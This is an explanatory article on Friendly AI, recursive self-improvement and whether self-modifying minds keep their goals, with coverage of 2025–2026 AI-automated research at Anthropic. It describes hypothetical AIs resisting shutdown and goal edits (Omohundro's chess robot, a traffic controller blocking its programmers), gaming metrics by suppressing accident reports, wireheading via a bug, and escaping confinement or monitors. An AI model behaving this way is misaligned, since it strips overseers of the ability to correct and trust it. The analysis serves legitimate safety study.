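# Friendly AI and minds that reprogram themselves

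## What "Friendly AI" means and where the idea came from

Friendly AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would benefit people and continue to do so while it rewrites its own code and grows far beyond human ability. The capital F distinguishes the technical term from the everyday word. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the idea in a book-length work in 2001, written for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had co-founded the year before. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

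The idea grew out of a worry about programs that can reprogram themselves. Engineers can test an ordinary program and then leave it alone, but a program that can change any part of itself can also change whatever made it safe, perhaps many thousands of times, with nobody checking each change. Yudkowsky wanted a design whose good behavior would survive those changes. He also hoped such an AI would help people become whatever they chose to be.

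### The definition of 2001

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that have advanced far enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition has no upper limit. It covers a system that has only just reached that point and also one that has gone enormously further. It is also a definition of behavior, not of machinery. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that always picked the first option in alphabetical order, if such a thing acted well and kept acting well as it modified itself. (He did not think it would.)

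His test case was an AI that runs traffic. He imagined a planet where the side of the road on which people should drive is a violent political issue, with Dexters favoring the right and Sinisters the left. A Friendly traffic controller doesn't need to join either party. Both want fewer accidents because they value human life, and they disagree about a question of fact that anyone can check by counting crashes. If driving on the left causes fewer, the Friendly action is to send cars to the left. The right action therefore depends on facts the programmers may not have, so the AI has to work it out instead of looking it up in a list of instructions for every situation.

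Yudkowsky made the traffic example simple on purpose, and he admitted that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people argue entirely in such terms. In real traffic, a higher speed limit saves everybody time but leads to some deaths, and counting crashes cannot settle how many minutes a life is worth. Yudkowsky replied to such doubts that designers still have something to aim at. If 95% of people agree that an AI wiping out the human species would be bad, that is a definite target, though a low bar. He thought that much closer agreement was possible, but the traffic example does not show that it is.

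### Agents, goals and utility

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions by what it expects them to bring about. A thermostat is not quite an agent, because it has no model of the room. Yudkowsky's example steers the room towards 73 degrees simply by turning on the cooling at 74 and the heating at 72. A planning AI has a model of the world as it is and another of the world as its goal describes it, and it chooses the actions that it predicts will lead from one to the other. Saying that an AI "wants" something need only mean that it chooses actions in this way. A mind's *goal system* is the parts of it that hold its goals and use them to choose actions.

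A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky called this a "supergoal" in 2001. For the traffic controller, it might be that few people die or get hurt. A *subgoal*, such as keeping a certain junction clear, matters only because the agent expects it to serve a final goal. Yudkowsky used a numerical example to show how a subgoal's value depends on what it leads to. A mind rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so A has a net value of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A then has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If circumstances change and the net value of A falls to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35 without anyone editing it. In the traffic example, A could be a clear junction and the event a change of the lights. If a new bridge carries the traffic elsewhere, the controller no longer has that reason to change the lights. Subgoals can appear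 and disappear in this way while the final goal stays the same. Yudkowsky blamed many mistakes in speculation about Friendly AI on confusing subgoals with final goals.

Later writers often put final goals in the form of a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action open to it, the agent multiplies the number for each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total, so its behavior depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the designers score the traffic controller only on accidents. The best possible score is zero accidents, and the controller can reliably achieve it by turning every light in the city red and leaving it red. The controller would be working as designed, but the designers forgot to account for people's need to travel.

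### The intelligence explosion, and why limits would not do

The case for Friendly AI assumes that people might one day be unable to switch off an AI that has a mistake in it. That assumption goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". A mind so far above the human level is now usually called a *superintelligence*.

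Good's machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted this condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the same passage without the condition, which is odd, since Friendly AI is more or less an attempt to meet it. The worry was older than Good's 1965 paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found that Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1959, and that Alan Turing had said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build his machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

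His argument gives the direction of change but not its speed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes two opposing pressures on that speed. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones may take more work and yield less. Yudkowsky and his colleagues still expected a fast rise. One reason, which was an argument rather than a measurement, was that cheap computers might be plentiful by the time somebody wrote the right software. In 2001 Yudkowsky had gone further. He thought a very rapid takeoff was most likely and advised designers to prepare for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or even hours.

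He also argued for preparing for the extreme case even if it was unlikely. To be cautious, someone forecasting a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He thought builders of Friendly AI should reason like the engineer. An AI that stays Friendly with vast powers over matter is probably safe to put in charge of traffic lights, but behaving well in that job is poor evidence of how an AI would behave with vast powers.

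This is why Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. Suppose a traffic controller behaves well only because its makers have falsely told it that a hidden second computer is watching and will shut it down if it misbehaves. If the controller improves itself and works out that there is no second computer, it will have no reason to behave. He granted that such tricks could work very well in the short term, but objected that they "will fail utterly in the long term", and a design for minds of any size has to work in the long term.

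In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) considered confining a dangerous AI by keeping it off the internet. They saw a weakness in this plan, which is that it sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. They also argued that if one team has built and confined such a system, other teams are probably close behind, and some may be less careful. They still thought confinement could serve as an extra precaution while people develop a safe AI.

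### What Friendly AI is not

Friendliness in this sense has little to do with a pleasant manner. An AI traffic controller that greets every driver politely could still cause crashes, and a curt one could be perfectly Friendly. The term also doesn't imply a copy of the instincts that make people friends with one another. Yudkowsky left open how a Friendly AI would work internally.

Readers often think of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his science fiction of the 1940s. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A robot traffic controller could hardly open a road under this law, because somebody would eventually crash on it. Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that such laws assume a machine that would do harm if nothing restrained it. In his view, "the issue is creating a Friendly will, not controlling an unFriendly will".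 A rule that conflicted with the rest of the machine's goal system would need a second rule to protect it from removal, and then more rules to block every line of thought that might get around it. The programmers would end up fearing each new ability the AI gained.

A Friendly AI would do what people ask so long as it hurts nobody else, but once mature it would give its programmers no special standing. If one of them asked the traffic controller for green lights all the way home, it would treat the request like any other driver's. Yudkowsky's model was Martin Luther King, not an obedient servant. Giving the programmers no special standing protects everybody else from them, which most people would welcome, but it also means they could not simply overrule the machine if they had made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky accepted this risk because he expected the AI to find and repair such mistakes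 itself.

Machine ethics is the study of how an artificial agent ought to behave. Friendly AI overlaps with it, but most of the 2001 book is about how to engineer good behavior into a mind and make it last. Yudkowsky found it "great fun" to theorize about what a Friendly AI should decide, but worse than useless without a theory of how the AI would come to learn such things and want to learn them.

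### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) was founded on July 27, 2000 to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to a timeline that a commenter compiled with an AI search tool and posted under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). According to the same timeline, MIRI admitted in 2024 that its founders at first wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI dated its change of focus to around 2003, but that date should not be taken too strictly, since the 2001 book already treats Friendliness as something that somebody has to design. By 2014 Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, were calling the old assumption "sheer anthropomorphism". They argued that an intelligent search for good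 plans can serve any goal, and that plenty of clever people are immoral.

Within a few years of publishing his book *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky offered the draft of a new chapter as the standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links to it. The chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", came out in 2008 in a collection on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Hibbard (2006) had already answered Yudkowsky's message in *Reply to AIRisk*. Yudkowsky had used an article by Bill Hibbard as an example of technical failure, and Hibbard replied that he had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network.

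By 2010 the definition had also changed, from what an AI does, as in 2001, to what it is trying to do. Yudkowsky and colleagues now described Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay "reliably stable under self-improvement". They explained the change with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell by inspecting the program that it would beat him, but an inspection could show that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. Similarly, no one can guarantee that a city will have no traffic accidents, but someone might be able to guarantee that the AI controlling the traffic is trying to prevent them, and that its next version will too.

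Muehlhauser and Bostrom published a short statement of the idea for the public in the spring of 2014. They argued that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would seek the resources on which people depend. Their example was a machine set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved mathematical problem. The machine would have a use for the matter and energy that keep people alive, even though it bore them no ill will. People could avoid this danger if they managed to encode humane values in the machine's utility function.

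The name "Friendly AI" began to fall out of use in 2014. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI that year, according to one recollection in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on October 23 but used "aligned" by November 20. MIRI avoided "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that teaching human values to an AI was the whole problem. Yudkowsky adopted the new word in 2015, according to another discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, and it became popular in 2018 with a newsletter and a research forum that had it in their names.

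"Friendly AI" and "alignment" are not quite synonyms. People use "alignment" in several senses, some of them close to the older term, but the discussion *Don't call it AI alignment* includes a definition in which AI systems produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". Suppose a mayor orders an AI traffic controller that gives green lights to loyal districts and red ones to the opposition. If it does exactly that, it is aligned in this sense, but nobody in 2001 would have called it Friendly. The older term implies that the AI benefits people at large and that it improves itself, while much work on alignment deals with systems that never modify their own code.

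### The three parts of the problem

Yudkowsky divided building a Friendly AI into content, acquisition and structure. Content is the knowledge needed to make the right decisions, such as which side of the road to use or how to weigh minutes against lives. His working assumption was that a Friendly AI should mostly go by what each person wants for themselves, and he later proposed extrapolating what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Acquisition is how the AI gets this knowledge. The traffic controller might study accident records, ask its programmers about hypothetical cases, and ask them to explain their answers. Structure is the design that makes an AI want to learn what is right in the first place.

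He expected acquisition to be the hardest in absolute terms, but he thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Any intelligent machine has to acquire knowledge and correct its beliefs, so anyone who can build one will have solved much of the rest. Structure has to make up for the programmers' errors, which he regarded as nearly certain. Suppose they have taught the controller that pedestrians do not count after dark. A controller that treats this as part of the definition of good traffic has no reason to question it, however intelligent it becomes, but one that treats it as a best guess about what is right becomes more likely to notice the mistake as its intelligence grows.

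This part matters most when an AI can modify itself. Yudkowsky told designers to assume that the AI understands its own goal system and can rearrange it at will, so whatever the programmers add will last only as long as the AI sees a reason to keep it. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", he wrote. He therefore wanted an AI that would reject bad changes to its goals because it regarded them as bad, rather than a goal system locked against changes.

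He was optimistic about the amount of work required, predicting that even a project racing for superintelligence would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He based this estimate on his own theory, without a working system as evidence. MIRI later gave up its plan to build a Friendly AI, and the difficulty of the problem was a main reason.

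## What it means for a mind to program itself

Yudkowsky designed Friendly AI for minds that reprogram themselves, but it is hard to say when a mind is doing that. In *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel noted that most web pages on "self-programming" were about people trying to change their own habits and character. Memorizing French verbs is only learning, but training oneself out of a bad temper is a deeper change, because a temper affects how a person deals with almost everything else. Goertzel wanted a similar distinction for machines. Roughly, ordinary learning changes the knowledge a program uses, while self-programming changes the program that does the thinking.

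### When learning counts as self-programming

The distinction is hard to apply because the same change can fall on either side of it. Goertzel imagined two systems that think using the same ten small programs. In System A, programmers have loaded the programs onto a very simple operating system. In System B, the programs are built into the system's foundations. Suppose each system improves one of the ten in exactly the same way. This looks like self-programming in B, which has rewritten its own foundations, but like mere learning in A, where the programs are just content and the foundations are untouched. Yet the improvement changes both systems' thinking in the same way.

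Goertzel's answer was to ignore where a part is stored and ask how much the system's intelligence depends on it. For any feature of a system over some period, he proposed this rough formula:

degree of self-programming = amount learned about the feature × how much intelligence depends on the feature

Here, a change to a system counts as learning only if the system's intelligence also increases. Intelligence depends on a feature to the extent that changes in the feature help predict changes in intelligence.

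The AI traffic controller from earlier can illustrate this with invented numbers between 0 and 1. Over a month, it learns the opening hours of every school in the city, which is a lot of learning (0.9) about something that hardly affects its intelligence (0.05). It also modestly improves (0.2) the routine it uses to predict the results of its actions, on which its intelligence depends heavily (0.8). Multiplying each pair of numbers gives the amount of self-programming, which is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the school hours and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the prediction routine. The controller did more than three times as much self-programming on the routine, even though it learned far more about schools.

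Self-programming is a matter of degree, and programmers may not notice when it happens. An AI could invent a way of thinking that becomes more important to it than anything its programmers wrote. Locking the original source code would not stop the AI from changing that way of thinking. Goertzel suggested that an AI should learn to recognize which of its own parts are critical, and take special care or back them up before changing them.

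Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, defined self-programming as composing new programs from a set of basic actions to reach a goal. At the first level a system uses only the actions it started with, at the second it also invents new basic actions, and at the third it changes the principles it uses to do both. Adjusting a few numbers inside an existing program doesn't count at all on this definition, whereas on Goertzel's it could count for a great deal. Since a modern language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, Goertzel's definition is more useful for current AI. Thórisson and colleagues also warned that a system that can program itself isn't necessarily better off than one that can't, because it has more ways to go wrong.

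### Seed AI and the four things it could change

Yudkowsky used the name *seed AI* for an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. Programmers write the initial version, and the AI then does most of the development itself. A seed AI has to be fairly capable already before its work on its own code is useful. Yudkowsky did not mean that an unintelligent program could make itself intelligent.

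A program can improve itself several times and then stop improving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gave the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it stops improving. Yampolskiy reserved the term *recursive self-improvement* for a system that also gets better at making improvements, and no such software existed in 2015.

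A self-modifying AI could change its knowledge, its methods, its improvement procedure or its final goals. The traffic controller changes its knowledge when it learns that a bridge has closed. It changes its methods when it adopts a new way to predict jams. Its improvement procedure is how it finds and checks new methods, and it would change that procedure if it switched from testing one idea a month on real streets to testing a thousand a night in a simulation. It would change its final goals if it stopped counting accidents to cyclists as bad.

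*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, an October 2026 survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues, describes the middle part of this range more exactly. It describes a learning system with three components. The *policy*, *h*, is how the system currently does its tasks, including what it knows. The *inductive bias*, *B*, is the set of choices that govern how it learns, such as which examples it trains on. The *update function*, *U*, is the procedure that revises *B*. In each cycle the system uses *B* and new experience to produce a new *h*, then uses *U* and feedback on its performance to produce a new *B* and possibly a new *U* for the next cycle. Pu and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement only if the system also revises *U* and then uses the revised version.

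Their example is a coding agent (an AI that writes and edits software by itself) that keeps submitting patches without testing them. It could change *h* by adding "run the tests first" to its standing instructions. It could change *B* by revising the rule that selects its training examples, so that it sees more corrected mistakes of this kind. Or it could change *U* by revising how it invents such rules. Instead of adjusting a single rule according to its number of failures, it would search through several candidate rules and try each one. Every later improvement may benefit from this change to *U*.

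In all three cases, someone outside the system sets the standard for accepting a change, and both that standard and the agent's objective stay fixed. The example therefore leaves out changes to final goals, which are what Friendly AI is mainly about. Goertzel's formula would largely miss them too. A traffic controller whose goal had changed to causing crashes could be exactly as intelligent as before, so its goals might score close to zero for criticality.

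Pu and colleagues point out that if a system can revise the criteria it uses to judge improvements, its scores may rise only because it is now measuring something else. A controller told to reduce reported accidents might improve its score most by making accidents harder to report.

### Editing oneself and building a successor

The word "self" is also hard to define. Yampolskiy noted that recursive self-improvement might replace most of a system's code from one generation to the next, and asked what the self would be if it isn't the code. One way to avoid the question is to say that the system is building a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, rather than improving itself.

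When a company uses one language model to help train the next, the old model usually stays unchanged. The new one has its own parameters, and both may run for a while. The term *successor* covers both an edited version of an AI and a new system it helps create, but the two cases differ in ways that matter for safety. If an AI edits itself, there may be no original to compare the result with unless somebody kept a copy. People can test a separate successor against the older model and decline to release it. But the older model may have little influence over its successor's goals, since the company decides what to train for. An argument that an AI would protect its goals while modifying itself therefore doesn't automatically apply to a model that is one contributor to a large project.

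The "self" that improves in such a project, if there is one, is probably the whole system of models, researchers, computers and tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this view. Good's intelligence explosion needs only a process in which each round of improvement makes the next one easier, and that doesn't require a single AI that rewrites its own code. Yampolskiy, however, counted mixed teams of humans and AIs as *indirect* recursive improvement, and doubted that "self-improvement" was the right word while the human scientists stayed the same.

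In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalled a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 that had to consider how much of the work people can still do before the term "recursive self-improvement" stops applying. He thought that if it is enough for AI to greatly speed up the work, recursive self-improvement has already begun. A harder case is an AI that does all the work while people only supply hardware and approve each step. They might eventually stop understanding the steps and approve them anyway because the AI argues that they are safe. Conitzer compared them with a judge who has to decide on bail after a computer has labeled the defendant "high-risk". Few judges would go against the label, and disagreeing with a superhuman AI about an even more capable one would be much harder.

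*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a test that doesn't depend on who does the work. A system shows *recursive gain* if it helps build a successor that is better at making improvements than it was, so that a similar step forward takes less effort or the same resources produce a larger one. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. The test is good but demanding, because someone has to measure how well each system improves the next. Most published figures measure only how well each system does its ordinary tasks.

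### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One of the best-known working examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The Darwin version tries out changes without requiring a proof, somewhat as evolution does.

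It starts with an archive that holds a single coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores, but also those with few offspring so far, and even weak agents have some chance.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature that might help.
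3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature. The copy is the child.
4. The program tests the child on programming tasks. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents added features such as better tools for viewing and editing files. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped, because some of their descendants did very well.

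Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all of the editing, however good its descendants had become, and that version improved less. This is the best evidence that the process was recursive, because the better agents seem to have been better at making further improvements.

Still, the machine changed only a small part of what it could have changed. The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents all stayed the same. In the terms of *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the machine changed its harness but not its model, and it changed only part of its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. According to Pu and colleagues, a later system called Hyperagents can edit its own improvement procedure as well as the agent that does the tasks.

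### AI research at the AI companies

The largest effort to improve AI with AI now takes place inside the companies that make the models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published the most detailed figures. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, used economic models to estimate how such an increase would affect research. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every model he tried implied that researchers' total output had more than doubled. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues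 disagreed.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude gets the code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

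It is harder to test whether an AI can choose what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the AI's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose poorly, this is evidence that Claude is improving, but not that it has better judgment than researchers. In June, the company said "We are not there yet" about full recursive self-improvement.

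Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). To lead means to do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the figure had been below 1% in February, and by August Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude rated its own share in a sample of about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's internal records, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

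*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team sought more independent evidence by studying Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

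The doubling is a rough estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lorica adds that the result varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

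Even a rough doubling matters, because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning sign. The company crosses the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

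None of this quite passes the test in *From Grind to Grasp*. Progress can speed up even while each new improvement takes more work, as long as the total amount of work grows fast enough, and a company that can run thousands of AI agents in parallel can do much more work. Anthropic's models are clearly helping to produce better models, but it is less clear whether each one makes the next improvement easier to find or just adds more workers to the search.

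### Could one system pull far ahead?

The case for Friendly AI is much more urgent if a single self-improving system could far surpass the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this could happen, but the economist Robin Hanson thought it unlikely, and they debated it at length in 2008 on a blog they shared. MIRI later republished the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" is a joking word for the sound of a sudden takeoff.

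They mostly agreed that growth could become very fast. Hanson pointed out that the world economy doubled about every thousand years in the age of farming and about every fifteen in the age of industry, and he thought machines might cut this to weeks. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together. Britain industrialized first and grew rich, but it did not come to own everything, because other countries copied its inventions and traded with it. Hanson also thought that intelligence consists mostly of a vast number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. If so, no single project is likely to produce more than a small part of them, and each will do better by buying or copying the rest.

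Yudkowsky replied that earlier inventions had never improved the inventor. Science made people better informed, but they still thought with the same kind of brain. An AI that rewrites its own thinking would use each improvement to find the next. He also thought that a few deep insights could matter more than a mass of detail, since human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains but can do far more. As for trade, he expected separate AI projects to find it hard to use one another's improvements if their designs were very different.

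The events of 2026 favor Yudkowsky's view of the power of feedback. AI is now speeding up AI development, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lifland and colleagues responded by moving their forecasts to earlier dates. All of them now expect that 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development. So far, though, the acceleration has taken many months to reach a factor of about two, far longer than the weeks or hours that Yudkowsky told designers to prepare for in 2001.

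The progress so far looks more like Hanson's picture. The system that improves is a large company with thousands of chips, many researchers, and competitors. Conitzer lists four startups working on recursive self-improvement, besides the major AI companies. Much of the research is public. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that a search on October 17, 2026 found 173 papers mentioning recursive self-improvement, 153 of them from that year. When Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, it managed every step by itself, but the result was poor, partly because he could give it so little computing power. That is some evidence against the idea of a lone program in a basement overtaking everyone.

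Secrecy could still let one company pull far ahead of the others. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Ideas can evidently pass from one company to another, as Hanson expected, and the companies try to prevent it. How far a leader gets ahead depends on the difference between its pace and its rivals'. If one company moves at double the old pace for a year while a rival stays at the old pace, its lead grows by a year's worth of ordinary progress. If both double their pace, the gap, in years of ordinary progress, stays the same. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so we can't tell from it which of these is happening.

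## Whether a self-modifying mind would keep its goals

What a self-improving AI does with any lead it gains depends on its goals, and an AI that can rewrite any part of itself can rewrite those too. People who first hear of Friendly AI therefore often object that it would sooner or later edit away whatever goals its makers had given it. The usual reply, called the goal-preservation argument, is that the AI could do so but would have no reason to. This argument offers some hope for a Friendly AI, but it is also one of the main reasons to fear an AI with the wrong goals.

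### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is about Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he thinks that would be bad. He might be content with his new desires once he had them, but he makes the decision based on the desires he has before taking the pill.

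Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an article from an online guide to AI alignment, applies the same logic to a paperclip maximizer. This is an imaginary AI that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If it stopped caring about paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so the change is bad by its present standard.

The argument has three premises:

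1. The agent can predict how it would behave after a change to itself, and what would come of that.
2. It judges the predicted future by the goals it has now.
3. It picks the option it rates highest, and it is able to carry out its choice.

If all three hold, the agent will reject any change to its goals that would serve its present goals less well. Some changes, however, would serve its present goals equally well or better.

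In 2001 Yudkowsky put the argument as a calculation about an AI with three final goals whose programmers try to remove the third. Suppose the AI controls traffic and wants few accidents, short journeys and quiet streets at night, and the programmers try to delete the goal of quiet streets. If the controller blocks the edit, its later self will work for all three goals, and 3 out of 3 of its present goals will be fulfilled. If it permits the edit, its later self will work only for the first two, and 2 out of 3 will be fulfilled. It therefore blocks the edit. Even an excellent reason for the edit won't change the controller's decision unless it bears on accidents, journeys or quiet.

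Yudkowsky meant this calculation as a warning. It describes an AI whose final goals are correct by definition, and he listed the preservation of present final goals among the tendencies that designers should avoid. (He wanted an AI that treats its goals as uncertain and so has a reason to accept correction.)

He also pointed out that goal preservation has little to do with selfishness. An ordinary goal-seeking AI aims for a future that contains a capable agent with its goals, and an unrelated agent with the same goals would do just as well. Surviving is just a simple way to make sure that such an agent exists. The argument therefore also applies to an AI that builds a separate successor, if it can choose the successor's goals. An AI whose goal is to do one irreversible thing has no use for the goal after doing it.

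### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made goal preservation part of a general theory of how advanced AI would behave. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to show certain tendencies, which he called "drives" because they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Besides protecting its goals, such a system would try to understand and improve itself, act rationally, avoid destruction and acquire resources. His favorite example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off.

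Omohundro explained the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change to a system's own code affects everything it does afterwards, so the benefits of a faster algorithm and the damage from a slightly altered goal both continue forever. A system therefore has good reason to study itself and state its goals clearly before it edits anything. An agent that loves books but skips this step might end up burning them after an accidental change or a suggestion from an arsonist.

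Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems would come to have clear goals even if they started without them. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could spend all their money driving in circles and never end up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent free of such inconsistencies behaves as if it had a utility function. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would look for its own inconsistencies and remove them.

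This is plausible, but it helps the goal-preservation argument less than it seems to. The traveler can break the circle by giving up any one of the three preferences, and the preferences themselves don't determine which. An AI that began with muddled goals would have to change some of them before it had a definite set to protect.

As for the third premise, Omohundro doubted that people could stop a very capable system from editing itself. If they blocked access to its own code, it would look for a way around the barrier. If they made it averse to changing itself, it might build a second program to make the changes instead. His argument does not apply to a system that cannot get around such barriers.

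### A formal test with three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, expressed the argument mathematically and looked for cases in which it fails. At every step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function (or the whole method of choosing actions) that it will use at the next step. It can always keep the one it has.

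The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. It multiplies later utilities by a discount factor γ for each step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after. The highest possible total discounted utility, with a utility of 1 at every step forever, is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this example.

Everitt and colleagues gave the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command, instead of a move, to replace its utility function with one that always gives the top score. Whether the AI uses the command depends on how it values the future, and they distinguished three ways it could do so.

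A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes it will keep choosing actions as it does now, however it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its modified self would choose differently.

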